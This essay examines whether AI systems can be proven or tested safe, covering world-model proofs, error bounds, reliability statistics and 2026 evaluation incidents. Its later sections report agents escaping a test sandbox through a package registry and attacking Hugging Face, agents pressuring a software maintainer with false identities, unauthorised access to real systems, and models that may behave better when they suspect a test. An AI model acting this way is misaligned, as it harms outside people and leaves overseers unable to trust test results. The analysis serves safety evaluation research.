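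The applications changed too. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, explains that the original aim was to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and ARIA decided this assumption had turned out to be wrong.

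By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had become an adviser and Nora Ammann had taken over as director (ARIA, 2026). In May, Ammann set out the programme's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, Ammann wrote, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

None of these reasons is that world models proved too hard to build, so the changes aren't evidence against the 2024 proposal. But the programme will now provide less evidence about the proposal, because the cancelled round would have dealt with messier environments than those of verified software.

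The case for starting with cybersecurity is strong. Ammann points out that in an earlier American programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The work on interfaces may matter more for Smith's question. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over writing proofs, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases where the rules give the wrong answer.

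ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. They aim to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, including code on millions of Android phones, and one goal is to contain AI agents. Galois, a software research company, is using ARIA money to develop Metron, a set of tests that measure how well AI systems reason formally about programs.

The theory teams are still working on the language for world models. Their ultimate goal, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, is to overapproximate "a wide range of application domains". By September, some of the projects had closed while others continued. One of the original application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now developing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA has not yet reported a certificate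 for an AI system that runs such a supply chain.

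## Can a world model of an open environment be good enough for a proof?

A pharmaceutical supply chain is an open environment, because nobody can list in advance every strike, fire, forged batch or change in the law that might affect it. Smith's argument applies directly to a certificate for an AI system that runs one. Nobody can learn from the proof what the world model leaves out. This alone doesn't make the certificate worthless, since engineers also trust bridges designed with incomplete models. The certificate's value depends on how accurate the world model has to be, and on whether anyone could check that it is accurate enough.

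### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique of the plans for provably safe AI, including Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. His basic objection, which was close to Smith's, was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and no machine in use today comes with a proof of what it will do in the physical world. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

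Dickson then considered what a proof about harm to people would require, and argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would take simulating several years in the life of a whole human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. When researchers at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

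Dickson also pointed out that the buyer of a provably safe machine has to know that the machine is the one described in the proof, with no altered chip or manufacturing defect. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. He concluded that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made a similar case in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, and he supports formal verification as one method among several. He thought that AI models with billions of parameters were far too large to verify directly, and that adding a world model didn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". The developers would still have to convince him that the world model matched a partly unknown reality. He would rather they spent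 the time listing possible threats and explaining why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

### The replies

In reply to both critics, Omohundro agreed that nobody was likely to verify a large AI model directly, so he wanted a gatekeeper to check a proof about each output instead.

The critics had also objected that nobody could prove a DNA sequence harmless. Hatfield-Dodds thought such a proof would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed one. In their scheme, a safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesiser couldn't make anything else. This is a good defence of their 2023 paper, but it works less well for the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, who, as Dickson quotes them, hope to keep the risk of harmful uses of a sequence below a stated bound.

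Omohundro argued more broadly that engineers already use models to design millions of safe bridges, and that an AI system could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the engineers' rules. Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still build in a weakness. Omohundro accepted that today's rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and took this as a reason to develop better formal models.

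The objection matters even if nobody has bad intentions. An AI system that searches thousands of verifier-approved plans for the one that uses the fewest resources will sometimes find a plan that seems to use few only because the world model is wrong about it. The model may therefore be less accurate for the plans the system chooses than for plans in general.

Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper, replied that a model can be accurate without being exact. The statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. She also gave the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but the engineers approximated it with three extra springs well enough for the robot to beat most people. She acknowledged that nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's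 error.

### What known physics leaves open

Omohundro's most ambitious reply was that people already have a complete base model of the everyday world. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Experiments support the theory at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, far more than the fewer than 10 involved in a chemical bond. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, had likewise said that harm should be "impossible according to the laws of physics".

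Some participants doubted that the theory covers that much. Even if it does, it would not have prevented the false alarm at Thule. The Moon's echoes obeyed physical laws that the radar's designers knew, but the designers had not accounted for the Moon.

Laws of physics describe how one state leads to the next, so a prediction also needs a starting state. In principle, physics might predict whether a cleaner will leave a hose running into a chemical tank, but the calculation would have to start from the state of the particles in the cleaner's brain. Ammann answered that a model which allows a range of possibilities doesn't need exact starting conditions. This is true, but somebody still has to show that the real situation is within the range, and if the range assumes that there is no hose, the laws of physics alone can't show that.

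The calculations are also far too large. One participant who shared Omohundro's view of physics estimated in 2024 that supercomputers could handle only about two nuclear particles from first principles, and an oxygen nucleus has 16. Physicists can handle larger systems by using approximations, but they often use experiments on those systems to choose and check the approximations.

Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't have to simulate anything. His example was a weight on a spring. If there is no friction, the weight's total energy *E* never changes:

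> *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

Here *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. Since the first term can't be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the weight will always stay within 10 centimetres of its resting point. The proof needs only a limit on the starting energy. But it works because energy is conserved, and nobody knows of a similar conserved quantity that would guarantee that a patient stays alive.

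Physics contains no definition of harm, so a specification has to state which arrangements of particles count as an injured person or a deceived voter. Dickson observed that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. A complete physical description of the photograph would therefore not be enough to determine whether an AI system may send it.

Physics helps most with small man-made objects. Omohundro's best example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring cells. A proof that treats memory as an array of ones and zeros misses this, but an electrical model of the chip could include it. The manufacturer knows the chip's layout, and the specification can be simple, for example that reading one cell never changes another.

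### How small must the error be?

Suppose someone has proved that, in the world model, a policy violates its specification within *H* steps with probability at most ε. Let δ be an upper bound on the difference between the model's probability and the real probability of any set of possible next events, given any history the policy can reach.

Now imagine a series of mixed worlds. In the first, every step follows the model. In the second, one real step comes first and the model determines the rest. The third begins with two real steps, and so on until all *H* steps are real. Each mixed world differs from the previous one at a single step. Before that step, both produce the same histories with the same probabilities. After it, both follow the model, so the same history leads to a violation with the same probability in each. Changing that one step can therefore change the overall probability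 of a violation by at most δ. It takes *H* such changes to get from the model to the world, so:

> P<sub>world</sub>(violation) ≤ ε + *H*δ

Suppose the certified probability is one in a million, the policy runs for 10,000 steps, and the public will accept a real risk of one in 10,000. Then 10⁻⁶ + 10,000δ must be no more than 10⁻⁴, so δ must be below about 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. The certified probability is only 1 percent of the acceptable risk, and the other 99 percent is an allowance for the model being wrong.

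The bound is for the worst case, and many errors in a model, such as getting the colour of boxes in a warehouse wrong, have no effect on safety. But to rely on a smaller figure than *H*δ, one has to know which errors are harmless.

Data alone can hardly establish a δ this small. Suppose a kind of event that the model treats as impossible really occurs with probability *p* at each step. The chance that it never appears in *N* independent samples is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or roughly e<sup>−*pN*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 10⁻⁸, engineers need about 3 × 10⁸ samples without the event, which take nine and a half years to collect at one sample a second.

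A large fleet of robots could collect that many samples much faster. But 3 × 10⁸ steps make up 30,000 runs of 10,000 steps, and 30,000 runs without a violation would show directly, with the same confidence, that the risk is below one in 10,000. In this example, the proof saves no testing if the only evidence for the world model is a record of clean samples. The proof is useful when people have other reasons to trust the model, such as well-tested physics, or when they can reuse the data for many policies.

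Checking the probability of an event that the model does include is harder still. If something happens about half the time, engineers need around 10¹⁶ samples to estimate its probability to within 10⁻⁸. At one sample a second, this would take 300 million years. A world model that requires precise probabilities for human behaviour is therefore infeasible, but one that requires only limits on what people can do is more promising.

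### A model that passed every test

The limit δ has to hold for every history the policy can reach, so a good average is not enough. Aguilar Martín (2026) demonstrated this in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. He gave AI models the written rules of a game and records of randomly played games, and asked them to write the rules as a program. A planner then used this program as its world model to choose moves. Developers usually accept such a world model if it reproduces every move in the sampled games.

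The game was a small variant of chess with an added rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive to the 100-move limit. This rule decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. Aguilar Martín left it out of the instructions. In 9 of 20 attempts, the AI model wrote a program that passed the check perfectly. In all nine, the sample happened to contain no game that the missing rule decided.

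Planners that used these nine world models scored about 35 percent against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 50 percent in an even match. A planner using a handwritten model that lacked only this rule scored 40 percent, so the nine AI-written models probably had other flaws too. A faulty model could still be more than 98 percent accurate on the positions that the planner visited.

If a rule affects a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that it affects none of *N* games is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For this rule, the chance is 36 percent with 40 games and 0.6 percent with 200, so a larger sample would probably have exposed the fault. But a rule that affects one random game in 10,000 has an 82 percent chance of going undetected even in 2,000 games.

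More examples did not reliably produce a correct program. The AI models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, translated the rules they were given but did not work out the missing rule from the games they saw. This may be a weakness of those models or of how Aguilar Martín used them, since the system built by Pan and colleagues later worked out the rules of many games by playing them.

It helps to test the world model in situations that a competent player would reach. In a second game, with hidden information, Aguilar Martín used a deliberately faulty model that passed 8,156 checks without an error and then lost every game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules, the check found four errors. Developers of an AI system for an open environment have no planner with the true rules, but they can at least collect data in the situations their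 own system seeks out.

### Events the model cannot describe

People estimate δ by comparing the model's predictions with records of what happened, and those records sort events into categories, as the model does. The Thule software recorded an echo from the Moon as coming from about 4,400 kilometres away. The model allowed echoes from that distance, so an engineer who checked the entry against it would have found nothing impossible. The event could therefore be missing from the estimate of δ either because it didn't occur while people were collecting data or because the software recorded it as something ordinary.

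Aguilar Martín proved a small result of this kind. He used a version of tic-tac-toe with a rule limiting what each player can see, and withheld that rule from the AI model. The resulting program reproduced every move but was right about what a player would see in only 2 percent of cases. The usual check cannot detect this error, however many games it covers, because the records contain positions and moves but not what the players saw.

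In July 2026 a similar omission helped AI agents escape from a test. OpenAI was testing the agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment, but a registry that supplied software packages had limited access to the internet. The agents got out through the registry, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that OpenAI's tests of the environment assumed the registry only fetched packages, when an agent could also make it send other requests. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

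*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". It notes that complex systems often fail because engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly and overlook the people and organisations around it. Researchers who systematically searched for hazards in an AI system for monitoring drug prescriptions, and in one for face recognition in criminal justice, found some that nobody had recognised before, but they had no way to tell how many they had missed.

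Engineers could add an allowance to δ for events they haven't thought of. But they would have to set it by judgement, and few people could defend a judgement that such events happen less than once in 100 million steps.

### Allowing for more than can happen

An overapproximation does not need precise probabilities because it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) discusses a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. Suppose the robot can slow down by two metres per second every second, and the specification is that it must never touch a person while it is moving. The world model lets people walk in any direction at up to three metres per second.

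At two metres a second, the robot takes one second and one metre to stop, and a person can cover three metres in that second. It may therefore travel that fast only if nobody could be within four metres. At half a metre a second, it stops in a quarter of a second, and a clearance of about 80 centimetres is enough. The proof does not depend on what the workers are thinking, and the robot can still do its job, though slowly.

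But three metres a second is only jogging speed. If the model also has to cover someone sprinting at 10 metres a second, the faster robot needs a clearance of 11 metres, which few warehouses can provide. If workers might step out from behind any shelf, the robot has to pass every shelf very slowly.

The warehouse's safety engineers can check this assumption fairly well. They can measure how fast people move, add a margin, and forbid running. A limit is also easier to test than a probability, because a single worker who exceeds it refutes it. But the model also has to cover everything else that moves, and the engineers could leave something out, such as forklift trucks.

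The method works much less well when the danger comes from what people might think or do after talking to an AI system. One researcher asked the advocates how they would construct an overapproximation of human psychology. If the world model allows any reader to react to any message in any way, no message can be proved harmless, and the only provably safe policy is to send no messages. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, has dismissed the idea that people can build sound and useful overapproximations. He seems right about persuasion but too pessimistic about slow robots.

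### Keeping several models

Another remedy is to keep a set of world models and require the certificate to hold in all of them. Aguilar Martín's chess game shows when this helps. Suppose someone who has seen no games thinks there is an even chance that the rule about counting pieces exists. After seeing 40 random games that the rule did not decide, they should still put the chance at about 26 percent. A careful person would keep both versions of the game, and a plan that works in both would be safe from this surprise. Someone who never thought of the rule would have only one version, and could not learn from the same 40 games that another was needed.

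Delgrange wants AI agents to do something similar while they learn. An agent would change its policy only if it could certify the change as an improvement in every world model that fits its data. Existing methods can do this in small problems but need a great deal of data. Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

He also suggests that a world model should include an estimate of each part's reliability. Suppose the delivery robot has learned mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model has no record of forklifts there, so it predicts that the shortcut is safe. The verifier should not certify the route until the robot has collected more data. The advantage is that nobody has to think of forklifts in advance, because the robot only needs to detect that it has little experience of the shortcut. Such an estimate would not have helped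 at Thule if the software had collected plenty of echoes but misinterpreted some of them.

Nobody can directly check that a set of models contains a true one. Engineers can remove models that disagree with the data and invite outsiders to propose new ones. If an observation contradicts every model in the set, they know that something is missing. But if all the models share an omission that the data never reveals, they will agree with one another and all be wrong. The Eastport panel's simulators had this weakness because they were all to use the same models of a Soviet attack.

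### Making a smaller claim

Developers can also restrict the certificate to conditions they understand. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend very small operating domains as one way to reduce the trust people must place in AI-based perception. The warehouse owner could fence off one aisle and certify the robot only for that aisle. The fence makes the aisle fit the model's assumption that no people are present. An inspector can check that assumption by walking along the fence, and a switch on the gate can stop the robot if anyone opens it.

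Omohundro's DNA synthesiser uses the same approach. The proof covers only whether the machine obeys the approved list, and biologists remain responsible for what is on it. Researchers have also formally verified parts of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, assuming that the aircraft respond correctly to its instructions. In each case people know what the proof assumes and who has to make those assumptions true. For the synthesiser, these people include the inspectors Dickson asked for, who would have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the machine.

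The restriction can also remove most of the value of an AI system. One participant in the debate about Dickson's critique imagined a program that sends ordinary requests over the internet and accidentally triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. To prove that this can't happen, the developers would need a model of all the software the program might reach. They could cut off its internet access, but many people want AI agents because the agents can use the internet.

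A restricted domain also needs a reliable way to detect that the system has left it. For a fenced aisle, a switch on the gate is enough. It is much harder to detect that a conversation with a medical adviser has moved from a routine question to a dangerous one, and doing so may require an unverified AI model.

### Limits of logic

Some arguments against safety proofs rely on theorems in logic, which describe real limits but are separate from the gap between a model and the world. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Kang and Kim use this result to prove that, under mild assumptions, no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. An AI system that is good at suggesting attacks or proofs may find some answers sooner, but it can't remove this limit.

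The theorem is about all programs at once, so people can still prove a particular program safe and use only programs that have a proof. Omohundro made the same reply to critics who raised Turing's result, saying that engineers don't need to verify every possible system because they can design systems that are easy to verify.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a stronger limit, that no fixed verifier can certify every case of safe behaviour once the cases become complex enough. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that can produce a given piece of data. The proof doesn't support this claim, because it shows only that a verifier can't prove that a very complex case is both safe and that complex, which follows from a 1974 theorem about complexity alone. A verifier may still be able to prove that the case is safe.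 For example, if the rule is that a car must not exceed 50 kilometres an hour, checking one commanded speed is easy however complicated the traffic is.

Omohundro made the opposite mistake when he argued that any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. He relied on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. For a physical system, the axioms are the world model. If they leave open whether someone will bring a hose, they don't imply that the tank is safe, even if nobody ever does. Kang and Kim add that some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given mathematical theory, even when the description of the program is perfect.

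These limits of logic force a verifier to reject some safe systems, which makes it less useful. The gap between the model and the world is more dangerous because it can lead a verifier to approve an unsafe system. Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe. The proof checker must have no relevant bugs, the mathematics must be consistent, the definitions must mean what people intended, and the real system must do nothing that the model rules out. Mathematicians also depend on the first three. The fourth applies only when something is put into use, and an attacker has a strong incentive to look for ways to violate it.

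### What has changed since 1985

Unlike the programs Smith described, a written world model puts its assumptions in one place, where other people can read and dispute them. It can also represent uncertainty. The software at Thule could not represent the possibility that an echo came from an earlier pulse rather than the latest one, but a modern world model could keep both possibilities open until further evidence arrived. These advantages don't apply to every world model. A large neural network trained to predict video, for example, is no easier to read than the programs of 1985.

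People can also revise a world model and prove the result again, as the game-playing system built by Pan and colleagues did. If an observation contradicted a rule while the system was exploring a game, it had to correct or withdraw the rule before it could continue playing. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, using ordinary coding tools, produced no proofs of a minimum cost in 12 runs.

The system's two wrong answers came from rules that excluded moves the real game allowed. In one level of the game, it had missed a way to collect fuel. In the other, it had inferred that a shot failed because the target was out of range, when terrain had blocked the shot. After the hint about a more efficient win, it corrected each mistake within four more attempts.

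Pan and colleagues then compared the proofs with the games' own code. They checked every relevant move and showed that five of the six proofs that a level was impossible could be extended to the real game. They could do this because the world was a program that they could search exhaustively.

The learned rules also worked well on moves the system had never seen. In one game, they correctly predicted the next layout in all 4,160 new cases. When the researchers secretly changed how another game worked, all 4,031 moves that followed violated the rules, so the change was easy to detect. In a third game, the rules wrongly rejected between 0.05 and 0.53 percent of valid moves.

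These results are impressive for rules learned from play, but far from the accuracy in the earlier example. Even the lowest of those error rates is 50,000 times 10⁻⁸. The perfect score on 4,160 cases shows only that the error rate is probably below about 0.07 percent. The games also had a fixed set of actions and gave immediate, visible feedback. Pan and colleagues have not yet tried environments with much hidden information, delayed effects or chance.

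The researchers' most useful finding for people who want to check a world model may be that a formal proof shows them which assumptions to test first, because it records which rules it depends on. The researchers put one false rule into a correct model of a game and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move that exposed it. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts when it had only the model, the proof and the game, and in 29 when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used. Telling it exactly which rule was false raised the number only to 30.

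## Can an AI system be tested under the conditions that matter?

Claude could look for the false rule in that game by trying moves, and a wasted move did no harm. Parnas objected that nobody could test missile defence software in real conditions before the one battle that mattered, or repair it during that battle. AI systems seem much easier to test and repair, because people use them all day and companies keep improving them. But some of the situations that worry people most have never occurred, and in 2026 several realistic tests reached people and computers outside the test.

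### Three divided by *n*

Suppose an AI system gets through 1,000 trials without a failure. The testers drew the trials at random from its operational profile, the kinds of situation it meets in use, with their frequencies. If the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the failure rate at which so long a run of successes would happen only 5 percent of the time:

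> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean trials, the system might still fail as often as three times in 1,000. At 99 percent confidence, that limit rises to 4.6 times in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, therefore ask for 4,600 clean trials to show, at that confidence level, that a safety system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

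The formula assumes that the trials don't influence one another, that testers notice every failure and that the system stays the same. Repairing software violates the last assumption, and a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Littlewood and Strigini report that Britain's nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new program, so its earlier record no longer counts.

### Even odds

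Suppose some software has run for *t* hours without failing. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, an observer who began with no opinion about the failure rate should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing.

A thousand quiet hours practically rule out software that fails every ten hours, but they fit many lower failure rates. If the software fails once in a million hours on average, a quiet test was almost certain. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, the test still had a 37 percent chance of being quiet. The observer has to consider every possible rate and weight it by how likely it made the quiet test. Averaged in this way, the chance of another *s* hours without failure is:

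> *t* / (*t* + *s*)

This is one half when *s* equals *t*, and one tenth when *s* is nine times as long.

Other ways to represent an observer with no prior opinion give somewhat different answers, but none lets a short test support a claim about a much longer period. Someone who already had good reasons to expect a million hours without failure could keep that belief after a 1,000-hour test, but the test would have added almost no support for it.

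Aviation regulators usually interpret their rules as requiring that an airliner's critical systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this standard would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy of software that just met this requirement would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

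Repairing faults as they appear improves software, as Parnas said, but the improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

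Testing to this standard is less hopeless for AI, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would cut the 1.1 million years to about 14 months. Simulation can be faster still. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives only one input a month in real use, testers who can try one every tenth of a second could check it against the same standard in about 16 days.

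An AI system that faces a dangerous decision once a month might resemble such a case, except that testers would have to invent the decisions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long series of simulated tests affordable. Confidence then depended more on the reliability of the test equipment and of the method for deciding which answers were right.

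### The missing one percent

Suppose that 1 percent of an AI system's real use takes place in conditions the testers never reproduced. The overall failure rate is then:

> 0.99 × (rate in tested conditions) + 0.01 × (rate in untested conditions)

If 1 percent of an AI system's use falls in untested conditions, testing the other 99 percent can't bring the upper limit on its overall failure rate below 1 percent. A million trials without a failure would put the failure rate in the tested conditions below about three in a million. The rate in the untested conditions could still be as high as 100 percent, so the overall rate could be about 1.0003 percent. A billion more trials of the same kind would lower that limit only to about 1 percent.

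The system may work perfectly in the untested conditions, but the tests give no reason to think so. Engineers also cannot estimate the failure rate in untested conditions from the rate in tested ones, as they might for a beam, because a small change in input can greatly change how software behaves.

Testers could soon close the gap if they could sample real use at random. A random sample of 300 cases would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the missing 1 percent. But there is no real use to sample before release, and the rare conditions may not arise for years afterwards.

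The missing 1 percent may also matter more than everything else. A failure rate gives equal weight to a bad recipe and a blackout. And an attacker who finds an input that makes the system fail will use it every time, so its rarity in ordinary use is no protection.

### How AI differs from SDI

Parnas's argument relied on several features of a nuclear attack that most uses of AI don't share, though a few uses might share nearly all of them.

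| | SDI | AI in everyday use | AI in rare, high-stakes situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated use | None before the battle | Constant | Little or none |
| Time for repair | None during the battle | Usually days or weeks | None if the harm is fast or permanent |
| Human intervention | Minutes at most | Often possible | Depends on the system's speed and powers |
| Safe state to fall back on | None | Usually, by stopping | Sometimes none |
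| Single decisive first use | Yes | No | Possibly |

Everyday use exposes faults that testers would miss. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A testing team would almost never see such a fault, but across a million copies in continuous use it would cause an error about every two days.

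An AI system is easier to repair than SDI's software would have been, though harder than most other software. A programmer can often fix an ordinary program by correcting a single line, whereas retraining an AI model can change its behaviour in many situations at once. The nuclear industry's caution about changed programs therefore seems even more appropriate for AI.

Most AI systems also have a safe action to fall back on when something fails. A chatbot can decline to answer and a delivery robot can stop, whereas a missile defence that stops lets every warhead through. An AI system that balances a power grid is closer to missile defence in this respect, unless it can hand control to simpler equipment.

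Everyday use of an AI system provides little evidence about situations that don't come up in it. An AI agent might get its first real opportunity to disable its monitoring systems without anyone noticing. A government might consult an AI system during its first nuclear crisis since adopting it. Years of translating documents and writing code wouldn't show how either system would behave, and a bad enough failure would leave no chance to correct it. Parnas's argument is a serious objection to relying on AI for nuclear advice but has little force against using it for translation, even if the same model does both.

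### A test that reached real people

Testers can try to create dangerous situations before they arise in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives AI agents hacking exercises in simulated networks for this purpose. In the summer of 2026 it gave the agents real internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

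According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with the company's Mythos 5 model. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

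This test was closer to real conditions than any that SDI's engineers could have run. The agents interacted with real websites and real people, and AISI found behaviour it hadn't expected. But because the test used real conditions, it also put outsiders at risk without their consent.

The runs also violated one of the assumptions behind 3/*n*, that the trials are independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The result of 10 out of 122 runs is therefore not a simple estimate of how often such things happen.

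Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem that arose by accident. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, which dated from January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. A failure that nobody notices is counted as a success, so the reliability of a record of clean trials depends on how well people searched for failures.

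All three organisations have since restricted internet access. AISI now expects testers to justify using the internet each time, and is building network controls that it hopes will keep the tests realistic. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September because one of them had gained limited internet access. It said in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

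AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm however the AI model behaves. This is surely right, but it rules out some of the conditions that testers most need to reproduce. For example, an agent tested only on a sealed network may first encounter the real internet when a customer uses it.

### AI models that recognise a test

The obvious compromise is to simulate the internet. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a study for AISI that put eight AI models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. A simulator made up the responses of websites and other services, so nothing the models did could affect anyone. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

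Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs. A later version, Mythos 5.1, tried in 0.3 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also wrote far more often in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether they would respect the limits people had set. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they could not confidently attribute the fall to better alignment, because the newer models might just be better at recognising tests.

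A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the AI model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model makes no attack in 1,000 test runs, but always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in 900 of those runs, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on its attack rate under those conditions is then 3/100, or 3 percent, instead of 0.3 percent. If it suspected a test in every run, the results would give no upper bound for those conditions.

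Testers also can't easily count how often a model suspects it is being tested. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers described it as at least partly a test of alignment. Some suspicions may therefore never have appeared in its reasoning, though the question could have prompted some of these answers.

Suspicion can also make an AI model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated. It might be more careful with results it took to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously, because in July Mythos 5 had described real targets as simulated.

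A clean test record can mislead even when the AI model does not suspect it is being tested. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasoning usually cited practical obstacles as the reason for stopping. Opus 5 and several others mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. GPT-5.5 might well have gone further if it had faced fewer obstacles, but none of the exercises tested this.

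Asking AI models what they would do is a poor substitute for watching them, though it takes little effort and is harmless. The researchers recreated the moment in July just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person if it had been given enough of this information. When it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

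In these exercises, one version's record was also a poor guide to how the next would behave. Delivery attempts rose from none with GPT-5.5 to 7 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

SDI's testers would have had to worry about everything their simulators left out, but not that the software might recognise a simulation and behave better because of it. AI systems might do this, and the problem may get worse as they become more capable. More trials of the same kind won't solve it.

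### Releasing in stages

One response is to gather evidence gradually from real use. Developers first release an AI system to a few people for work in which mistakes do little harm, then extend it to more people and more important work if its record is good. Littlewood and Strigini suggested something similar for other software, with less demanding requirements early in a system's life. They wanted people to make this decision openly, as a judgement about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the evidence could prove.

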